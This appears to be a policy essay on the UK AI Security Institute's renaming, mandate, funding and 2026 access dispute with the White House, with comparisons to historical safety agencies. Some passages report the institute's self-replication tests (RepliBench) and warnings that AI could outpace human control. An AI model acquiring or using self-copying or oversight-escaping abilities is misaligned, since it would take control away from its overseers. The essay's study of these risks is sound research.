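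There was no election or change of prime minister between the two announcements. But in May, Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and hundreds of scientists and executives had signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

On 7 September the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described its mission as building a research team to "evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". It argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests for this risk, because companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". Yet twelve days later, ministers still listed strengthening British AI and delivering public-sector uses of AI among the taskforce's jobs, in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023).

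In November, the government moved the safety research and evaluations to the new AI Safety Institute and kept the work on British capability and public sector uses in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*). Donelan told a House of Lords committee that the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*).

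The documents support the view that the body moved from promotion toward safety. The split was much easier than that of the US Atomic Energy Commission, because the taskforce had worked for only a few months and had no reactors or factories to defend. The split was also incomplete in the same way as the one between American export control and trade promotion, since both halves still answered to one minister.

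### The 2025 renaming

Labour won the 2024 election and kept the institute. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. The Paris AI summit had ended three days earlier (*UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*, Infosecurity Magazine). He said Britain would "reject the doomsayers and the pessimists", but added that it could not enjoy the benefits of AI without reducing the risks (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*).

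The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". He also told the institute to test both open and closed models from any country.

Kyle presented this as continuity. In his statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, he said the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". Hogarth, still the chair, agreed that the focus "from the start has been on security", according to DIGIT, a technology news site.

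The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, objected that the government had "explicitly cut out" attention to bias. In the same statement, carried in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, it also mentioned effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. Kyle replied that other parts of his department dealt with bias, through work on checking AI systems and a grant competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. That competition offered up to £400,000 when it opened in 2023, too little to replace the work of a national institute.

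The AI Now Institute, an American group critical of the technology industry, was more worried about the UK institute's work with the Defence Ministry's laboratory. The group's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* described this work as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence and national security. Helping the armed forces use AI would be a promotional task for the UK institute. But Kyle described the joint work as assessing what advanced AI could do in sciences with both civilian and military uses, which is testing. Nothing the UK institute has published suggests that it builds AI for the armed forces, though such work could well be secret.

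The same announcement, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, included an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. So ministers were seeking business from a company whose models their own institute tests, although the institute itself did not have to win it.

### Whether the work changed

Kyle's claim of continuity can be checked against what the institute studied before and after the renaming.

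| Subject | Before February 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, biological and chemical misuse | Central | Central |
| Loss of human control | In the founding scope; tests of how well models act on their own | More tests, and a large grant programme |
| Crime | Little separate work | New team with the Home Office |
| Misinformation and persuasion | In the founding scope | Large experiments on political persuasion |
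| Bias | In the founding scope; at least one published test | Excluded |

Loss of control is the most useful subject to check because it need not involve a criminal or a foreign enemy. An institute that had narrowed to ordinary national security would probably have dropped it. Kyle kept it, telling Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves".

The institute continued to work on safety after it changed its name. In April 2025 its researchers published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers without permission. The best models could already do many of the separate steps, such as renting computing power, but had trouble with others, such as passing identity checks. The institute's research agenda, published the next month, included autonomous systems, control and alignment. In July, with support from companies, charities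 and other governments, it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend. For comparison, the institute's main grant programme under its old name, for protecting society from AI risks, had a budget of £8.5 million.

The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The tests were simplified and run under controlled conditions, so the results don't show that a model could escape from a well-guarded company. But the institute would have had little reason to run these tests if it cared only about criminals and spies.

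The AI Security Institute's work on persuasion also suggests that the narrowing was milder than critics feared. Its home page features a study, published in *Science*, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with AI models. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. That is a problem for democratic debate even if no foreign government is involved.

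Kyle's account is wrong about bias. When the institute launched in 2023, its planned work ranged from "social harms, bias and misinformation" to loss of control, according to UKAuthority's *UK Government launches AI Safety Institute*. In early 2024 the institute published a test of whether a model gave different career advice to people of different classes and sexes. Bias was never the institute's main concern, but it was part of the work until Kyle removed it.

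Hogarth's claim about security is better supported. Three of the taskforce's seven outside advisers in September 2023 came from national security: the director of GCHQ, the deputy national security adviser and the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. By the end of October, the taskforce had 11 partner organisations, working on biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour by AI models, according to Hogarth's second progress report (2023).

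The renaming therefore narrowed the institute's mandate, by removing one subject and giving more weight to crime. It had much less effect on the research, and work on loss of control seems to have grown. This assessment of the research is based on what the institute has chosen to publish, so it could miss a shift in unpublished work for the police or intelligence services.

The institute also compares Chinese and American models, as its American counterpart does, but it groups them by whether they are open or closed rather than by country, which is the comparison that defenders need. On its home page it reports that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Both open models are Chinese, and the best closed ones are American.

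### From £100 million to £120 million more

The first £100 million is a poor baseline for the institute's budget. Ministers announced it for the Foundation Model Taskforce, when much of the plan was to buy AI and build infrastructure, and they did not say how much was for safety. It came on top of about £900 million for computing power, so the government was initially spending far more on the means to build AI than on any body that might test it.

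Press comparisons with the much less well funded American institute imply that the British institute had $80 million to $90 million for 2026, which is between £60 million and £70 million at $1.30 to the pound.

In October 2026 HM Treasury announced an "additional £120 million" for the institute, in the same package as the AI biosecurity laboratory. It did not say how many years the money would cover. If existing funding continues, the addition would raise a budget of £65 million a year by about 60% if spent over three years, or by less than 40% if spent over five.

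The package also gave another £60 million to the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies. This was half the new money the institute received, but the split doesn't reflect the government's overall priorities. In 2025 ministers had already promised up to £500 million for sovereign AI, several times the institute's annual budget.

A month later, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, cited another £500 million in the Budget for "testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils". If this includes the institute's £120 million, the institute gets less than a quarter of the total, though a quick reader could easily assume it gets all of it.

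Britain is therefore spending heavily both to promote AI and to protect against its risks. The money for companies goes through a separate fund, so the institute's staff do not have to choose between testing models and helping British firms sell them.

### Seventeen days without early access

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. An American official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official also said that the companies were American and that this had been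 "our policy with every new frontier model".

Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, saying that only certain American organisations could use it. It was working with the US government to extend access at home and abroad. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was one of two times in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. Anthropic and OpenAI had also launched several other models on 22 September, two days before the news broke.

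Most accounts describe a request, but *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) calls it an order. The difference may have mattered little to Anthropic, because the US government had restricted foreigners' access to two of the company's models earlier in the year and Anthropic knew what might follow if it refused.

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had privately lobbied for the reversal, according to Butcher's summary. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the report, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

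Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that the institute regained access after 17 days, which is the time between the two press reports. The interruption probably lasted longer, at least for Anthropic's models, because the company had withheld Mythos 5.1 before Politico published its story.

The White House had a reasonable security argument, since American agencies might want time to repair their systems before more people learn what a new model can do. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software, and they need that time too. A delay could also make the models less safe for Americans. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the British institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release. A company has less time to fix a weakness if testing starts late or only after release.

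Nobody outside the companies and governments can tell whether the missing tests would have found anything serious. The institute could still examine models once they were public, but by then anyone else could look for the same weaknesses.

### The November 2026 letter

On 29 November the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote a four-page letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. Burnham read two passages from it to a parliamentary committee the next day, and his office published the letter.

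The directors warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, which seemed to be speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" whether AI might eventually build better AI without any human involvement. Their main conclusion, which they also described as highly uncertain, was that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times (2026), *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

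That news story also attributes to the letter the claim that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months". According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), those were the words of Burnham, who was less cautious than the directors.

The letter is strong evidence that the institute still covers loss of control, almost two years after "safety" was dropped from its name. It is weaker evidence of the institute's independence, because Burnham wanted to put AI at the top of his G20 agenda and asked for the letter to be published. A warning that ministers did not want to hear would be a better test of independence.

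Burnham used the letter to call for an international agreement on four principles:

- people can control AI systems and step in when something goes wrong;
- developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

He offered the institute's expertise to other countries and said it would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. This gives the institute a larger diplomatic role. The standards could promote British influence as well as safety, but the principles concern control and disclosure. The American institute's mandate, by contrast, calls for national dominance of standards.

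Burnham, a Labour prime minister, also credited Sunak, a Conservative, with creating the institute. It has now worked under three prime ministers from two parties, and none of them has tried to close it. That record gives the institute some protection, but only if the next government also wants to keep it.

### What voluntary access leaves exposed

The institute is part of the technology department, and no law establishes it. In February 2025, Kyle changed its name and dropped a subject from its work without a vote. He sent Parliament a written statement ten days after the speech in Munich; the Commons had been in recess. A later technology secretary could drop loss of control in the same way, or give the institute the promotional jobs its predecessor had.

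Some people outside government would like the institute to do more for industry. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggested that it help win customers for British companies that check AI systems, though they acknowledged that ministers would have to widen its mandate. The government has estimated that this business could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support. Like American support for vaccine makers, such help need not count as a promotional mission. But an institute that wanted these companies to succeed might be slower to point out that their checks were poor.

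AI companies can also withdraw their cooperation or limit what outsiders may publish. At the committee hearing, the Labour MP Liam Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how it used AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that he had been talking directly to the leading laboratories and that some wanted governments to intervene. That is encouraging, but a company that supports rules in general may still prefer to keep an embarrassing result private.

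In November 2024 Kyle promised a law that would make the companies' voluntary testing commitments binding and turn the institute into a more independent public body. Two years later there was still no such law. The bill that Burnham promised to pass in November 2026 covers the cyber security of essential services and data centres. According to his office's description, it would not give the institute a right to test models.

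There is a good argument for keeping access to models voluntary. A company that trusts the testers may give them a version of a model without its usual safeguards, and let its engineers answer questions and listen to suggestions. If the law required access, the company's lawyers might insist on providing only what the law specified. The institute has found many weaknesses without any legal powers.

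The events of September weaken that argument, because the companies' goodwill did not determine the outcome. A British law could not have determined it either. If the US government forbids a company to share a model and Britain requires it to, the company has to break one country's rules or keep the model out of Britain. The EU's power to restrict sales gives it some leverage, but using it would deny European customers the model. Britain is a smaller market, so threatening to restrict sales would give it less leverage.

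A statute would protect the institute more from British ministers than from the US government. Parliament could list the harms the institute must study, require it to publish its findings unless there was a specific security reason not to, and require a parliamentary vote before a minister could remove a harm from the list. Parliament could do all of this without the cooperation of an American company or the US government.

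## Whether rivalry explains the changes

The American and British AI institutes both opened in November 2023 with much the same job. Three years later, the British one has more money, staff and freedom to publish. Comparisons like this are the best available test of whether rivalry changes a safety body's purpose. The table covers eleven bodies but not the other AI institutes, which are too young to have much history.

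| Body | Founding crisis | Dual mandate at birth | Statutory footing | Changes of name | Real budget trend | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), 1946 | Soviet rivalry | Yes, with weapons; reactors added in 1954 | Yes | None | Not scored | Separation |
| International Atomic Energy Agency, 1957 | Nuclear rivalry | Yes | Yes, by treaty | None | Not scored | Mission held |
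| Recombinant DNA committee, 1974 | Scientists' safety concerns | No, but its parent funded the research | No | One | Not scored | Narrowing |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), 1975 | Distrust of the AEC; oil embargo | No | Yes | None | Well below its 2010 peak | Held, then partly hollowed out |
| National Security Agency's defensive side, 1981 | Soviet interception | Yes | Partial | Several | Not scored | Separation of civilian work; the rest unclear |
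| US export control bureau, 1987 | Soviet purchases of technology | No | Lapsed from 2001 to 2018 | One | Up 5% from 2010 to 2022, then 47% by 2026 | Partly hollowed out |
| Coast Guard's older duties, from 2001 | September 2001 attacks | No | Yes | None | Environmental protection down over 40% | Narrowing |
| Biomedical research authority (BARDA), 2006 | Anthrax letters | No | Yes | None | Not scored | Broadened, then partly hollowed out |
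| Cybersecurity agency (CISA), 2018 | Russian election interference | No | Yes | None | Up 45% from 2019 to 2023, then down 18% | Hollowed out |
| US AI institute, 2023 | Fear of the technology | No | No | Two | Down about 6% since 2024 | Narrowing, then partly hollowed out |
| UK AI institute, 2023 | Fear of the technology | No, but its predecessor was promotional | No | One | Rising, if the new money adds to the old | Mission held, slightly narrowed |

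"Not scored" means that the money is secret, is mixed with spending on other work, or has no steady series behind it.

None of the eleven bodies counts as a conversion, but that result depends on judging each by what most of its staff do. A reader who gave more weight to decisions at the top could say that Trump converted export control when his administration began taking a share of the revenue from chip sales to China, and that Commerce Secretary Lutnick converted the AI institute when he told it to seek dominance of standards. One could also date a conversion at the AEC to 1954, when Congress told it to promote reactors. The table lists this as an added duty because the same law made the AEC responsible for reactor safety.

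Some of the institutions could be scored more favorably. Trump's officials would say that CISA has gone back to its core mission. The recombinant DNA committee lost its role partly because the hazard turned out to be small, which is arguably a success. But someone who thinks bias is among the worst harms of AI would score the British institute less favorably and say that it has narrowed more than slightly.

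The rows are also not independent. Decisions by the second Trump administration account for much of the outcome at five of the eleven bodies, so those five are closer to one observation than to five.

### What had just happened before each change

| Date | Change | Rivalry at the time | Time since a new party took office |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1954 | Congress tells the AEC to promote reactors | Intense | 19 months |
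| October 1974 | Congress splits the AEC | Relaxed | Almost 6 years |
| July 1985 | Congress creates a separate head for export control | Intense | 4½ years |
| 1994–1996 | Clinton administration loosens export controls | Low | 1 to 4 years |
| August 2018 | Congress gives export controls a permanent legal basis | Rising | 19 months |
| July 2024 | Congress tells the NRC not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily | Intense | 3½ years |
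| February 2025 | UK government renames and narrows its AI institute | Intense | 7 months |
| February–August 2025 | Trump administration shrinks CISA, fires an NRC commissioner, rewrites the AI institute's tasks and cancels BARDA's mRNA vaccine projects | Intense | 1 to 7 months |

Rivalry is most plausible as an explanation for the changes of 1985 and 2024, when it was intense and no new party had recently taken office. But Congress moved in opposite directions, strengthening a protective office in 1985 and nudging a safety regulator toward helping the industry in 2024. The laws of 1954 and 2018 also differed. In 1954 Congress added a promotional duty, and in 2018 it mostly strengthened control. These laws are weaker evidence because each came soon after a change of party, which could also explain it.

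Of the four laws that Congress passed with a rival in mind, two favoured promotion and two favoured protection. We would expect this if rivalry makes legislators care more about a technology in general, which raises both rewards in the two-task model. Four laws are far too few to show that the effects balance out, but they cast doubt on the idea that rivalry pushes only toward promotion.

A change of government explains the American events of 2025 much better than rivalry with China does. The United States was already competing hard with China between 2022 and 2024, when CISA's staff grew by more than a quarter, Congress raised the export control bureau's budget and the Biden administration founded the AI institute.

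The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the same day Trump took office, and the model alarmed many people in Washington. That could help explain why Lutnick told the AI institute to assess foreign models, but it can hardly explain the cuts to CISA or the cancelled vaccine projects.

Rivalry may better explain which tasks survived than when the cuts came. The American AI institute kept its work on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons but lost its work on identifying AI-generated content, and the export control bureau gained enforcement agents. One clear exception is that the first people the Trump administration removed from CISA included staff who worked on foreign disinformation, whom a government guided mainly by rivalry would have wanted to keep.

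Industry influence can explain the direction of some changes, but it explains their timing less well. Nvidia wanted to sell chips to China as much in 2022 and 2023, when the government was tightening its rules, as it did in 2025. Most utilities held back from nuclear power when Congress told the AEC to promote it, and industry leaders were among those worried by the cuts at CISA. Industry influence is a more convincing explanation in lower-profile cases, such as the NRC's decision to let the Davis-Besse plant delay an inspection.

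If fading public concern were the main cause, safety bodies should weaken in quiet periods. The recombinant DNA committee did, but the bodies covering hacking, pandemics and AI weakened in 2025, which was not a quiet period in those fields. Public concern explains separation much better. Congress split the AEC after years of environmental protest and public doubts about reactor cooling, and two agencies that were not founded in response to a rival changed after disasters.

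### Dual mandates without a foreign rival

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a duty to promote air travel until October 1996, five months after the ValuJet crash. The timing suggests that the duty ended because of public concern rather than a change of party. Bill Clinton had been president for almost four years, and the Senate agreed to the final bill by 92 votes to 2, according to Voteview's *104th Congress > Senate > Vote 919*.

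The law ranked the FAA's two duties but kept both, although its section title is "Elimination of dual mandate". The US Congress put safety and security at the top of the list of matters the FAA must consider and struck out the word "promoting". But it kept "encouraging" and added a reference to new aviation technology. The current text, in US Congress' *49 U.S.C. § 40101*, still includes "encouraging and developing civil aeronautics". When the two duties conflict, having them ranked is better than having them equal.

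The new ranking also did not stop the agency from deferring to industry. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, leased seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated the safety of drilling. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and releasing about 4.9 million barrels of oil. A month later the department decided to break up the MMS. The interior secretary, Ken Salazar, said it had "three distinct and conflicting missions", as quoted in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011). By October 2011 three separate bodies were doing its work.

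The official commission on the spill agreed, concluding that the service had had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" since its creation, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. This is plausible because more drilling meant more revenue. But Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, examined the agency's internal workings and found that the dual mandate was not the main cause.

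Carrigan distinguished two conflicts that Salazar had treated as one. Revenue collection could not easily have overshadowed safety, because the revenue and offshore staff worked in widely separated parts of the organisation. Leasing and safety were close together, so one could weaken the other. The department had deliberately put them together because the two bureaus that did the work before 1982 had failed to coordinate it. Carrigan attributed the emphasis on drilling mainly to political pressure and what the public wanted.

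Other evidence suggests the same. *Why Agencies Fail*, an academic blog post, argued that the MMS was doing what members of Congress from the Gulf region expected when it sped up permits. Public attention had also faded. Salazar's chief of staff, Tom Strickland, told The Denver Post (2010) that industry and regulators had become complacent after decades without a disaster. The newspaper found that the MMS approved 20 more drilling plans after the rig exploded.

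Carrigan's account gives reason to doubt that reorganisation alone would have prevented the spill, but it doesn't make the breakup pointless. A regulator with no leases to sell would have faced the same politicians with one less reason to agree with them.

Carrigan also tested the idea on 144 US federal agencies, to avoid relying on a few memorable disasters. The data were scores that George W. Bush's budget officials gave nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. Agencies that combined regulation with other work met their goals less well, even after Carrigan allowed for differences in funding, politics and policy area. The usual explanation is that staff with several goals don't know which matters most. Carrigan found that this was part of the problem, but not the most important part.

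A later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, found that agencies with more programmes struggle largely because they have to take conflicting stances toward the same people. The AEC had to do this with reactor builders, and the Commerce Department now has to do it with Nvidia. However, these scores are limited evidence about safety because they measure whether an agency met its stated goals, some of which may have been promotional.

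Biber explains the same kind of failure by what officials can measure. The US Forest Service's duties include supplying timber, protecting wildlife and providing for recreation, and critics have accused it of putting timber first. In Biber's account, this can happen even if no company has captured the agency and nobody is slacking, because timber is easy to count and cutting it harms goals that are harder to measure. Habit and the need to recruit people committed to a mission make the problem hard for an agency to fix from within. The explanation would also fit the MMS, which could count barrels and dollars but not the blowouts it had prevented. It is compatible with Carrigan's explanation, since politicians tend to ask for results they can count.

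The Forest Service, the FAA and the MMS had no foreign rival, but all struggled with several duties, so a duty to promote can undermine a duty to protect even without rivalry. Safety bodies can also weaken without a dual mandate, as CISA and the NRC had protective mandates when they lost staff or independence. A dual mandate doesn't guarantee failure either, since the International Atomic Energy Agency has kept to its mission for almost 70 years with duties to both promote and protect.

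### What studies of agency survival can tell us

Statistical studies don't rely on a few famous cases, but they measure something slightly different. Lewis studied 426 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and estimated each agency's risk of ending in a given year if it had survived until then. The risk was about two and a half times as high in wartime, which Lewis attributes to presidents reorganizing agencies to support the war. It was about 67% higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action.

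The wartime result is limited evidence that rivalry endangers agencies, because it comes from only three wars, in Korea, Vietnam and the Persian Gulf. The Cold War also covered all but about six years of the period, which leaves almost no years without a rival for comparison.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, reanalysed the data after removing temporary agencies and a few others. Of the remaining 398 agencies, 227 (57%) had ended by the end of 1997. The risk of termination started low, peaked about five years after an agency's creation and then mostly declined. Carpenter and Lewis argue this is because politicians learn about an agency mainly from rare events such as scandals and disasters. Ending an agency is costly and hard to reverse, so they wait until they know enough about it. This explanation also fits their finding that large budget deficits made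 terminations less likely, since closing an agency costs money at first.

If the AI institutes followed this pattern, they would reach their riskiest age around 2028. But the American institute is a small office inside another agency and the British one operates within a different political system, so this estimate is rough.

An agency's design also affects how long it lasts. In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) found that agencies insulated from the president last significantly longer. The insulation can be fixed terms for an agency's leaders, or a limit on how many can come from one party. Lewis argues that Congress has less reason to close insulated agencies because they stay closer to what it wants. Trump fired an NRC commissioner even though NRC commissioners have both kinds of protection. Results from before 1998 may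 therefore overstate how much insulation protects agencies today.

The larger difficulty is how the studies define an ending. Neither study of termination counts a change of name alone or the transfer of a whole agency to a new parent. Carpenter and Lewis considered counting agencies that budget cuts had left ineffective, but decided against it, partly because they thought such cases were rare. Under these definitions, the AEC ended, while CISA survived the loss of a third of its staff and the American AI institute survived two new names and a new list of tasks.

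An agency converted to another purpose would also count as a survivor. It might even last longer than one that kept its original mission, because the government that converted it would have less reason to close it. It can also be a mistake to treat an agency's closure as the end of its mission. Congress created the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961. The State Department absorbed the agency and took over its functions in 1999, after the Soviet Union, the rival that had justified the agency, no longer existed.

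### Safeguards that held and safeguards that failed

Separation worked fairly well for nuclear safety research, which has had its own office in the NRC since 1975. It helped computer security much less, because NIST still depended on the National Security Agency's experts after Congress put it in charge of civilian standards.

Splitting an agency can also have drawbacks. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) concludes from a formal model that one organisation with competing missions can do better than two if the underlying tasks need coordination. The Interior Department combined leasing and safety in the MMS for that reason.

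In 2025, Trump could order the NRC's panel of outside reactor experts cut only to the legal minimum, because a statute protected it. The White House's pandemic preparedness office also had statutory protection, but his officials still shut it for a time. Legislation seems to be better at preserving a body's existence and formal duties than at keeping it staffed.

Protected funding has a mixed record even within the FAA. Taxes on air travel go into a dedicated trust fund, which still pays for most federal aviation programmes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Civil Aviation Programs* (2025). But the taxes had expired by 1996, and in the conference report on that year's law, the US Congress warned that the fund's surplus would run out by December. A dedicated tax spares an agency some of the yearly fight over money only while legislators keep renewing the tax. Fees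 can also be used to put pressure on an agency, as when Trump ordered caps on the NRC's hourly charges.

A duty to publish works best when the law specifies what must be published. The 1996 aviation law required the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, to classify accident data and publish them regularly, and the board still publishes them. The same law barred the FAA from disclosing safety information that companies had volunteered if disclosure would discourage them from volunteering more. Legislators could similarly require test results to be published for released AI models, while keeping confidential what developers share before release.

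The US government's published report on software flaws failed to inform because it left out the number of flaws kept secret. The American AI institute has no legal duty to publish, which made it easy for the White House to stop the institute's reports on leading American models.

Inspectors with legal powers have had some success in biological laboratories, where violations have led to fines. In 2014, however, Congress ended the inspector general's annual reports, which had provided outside review of the Coast Guard's older duties.

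Biber distinguishes between monitors that can only comment on another agency's decisions and monitors that can block them. The board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons plants can only make recommendations. The US Fish and Wildlife Service has more power, because other agencies must consult it to make sure their projects won't drive a species to extinction, and citizens can sue agencies that don't. Stronger monitoring better protects a goal that an agency would otherwise neglect, but it brings more lawsuits and delay.

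The monitor's goals also matter. One of Biber's examples of strong monitoring is the president's budget office, which reviews other agencies' rules for economic efficiency. Since 2025 the same office has reviewed the NRC's safety rules, on behalf of a president who thinks the agency is too cautious.
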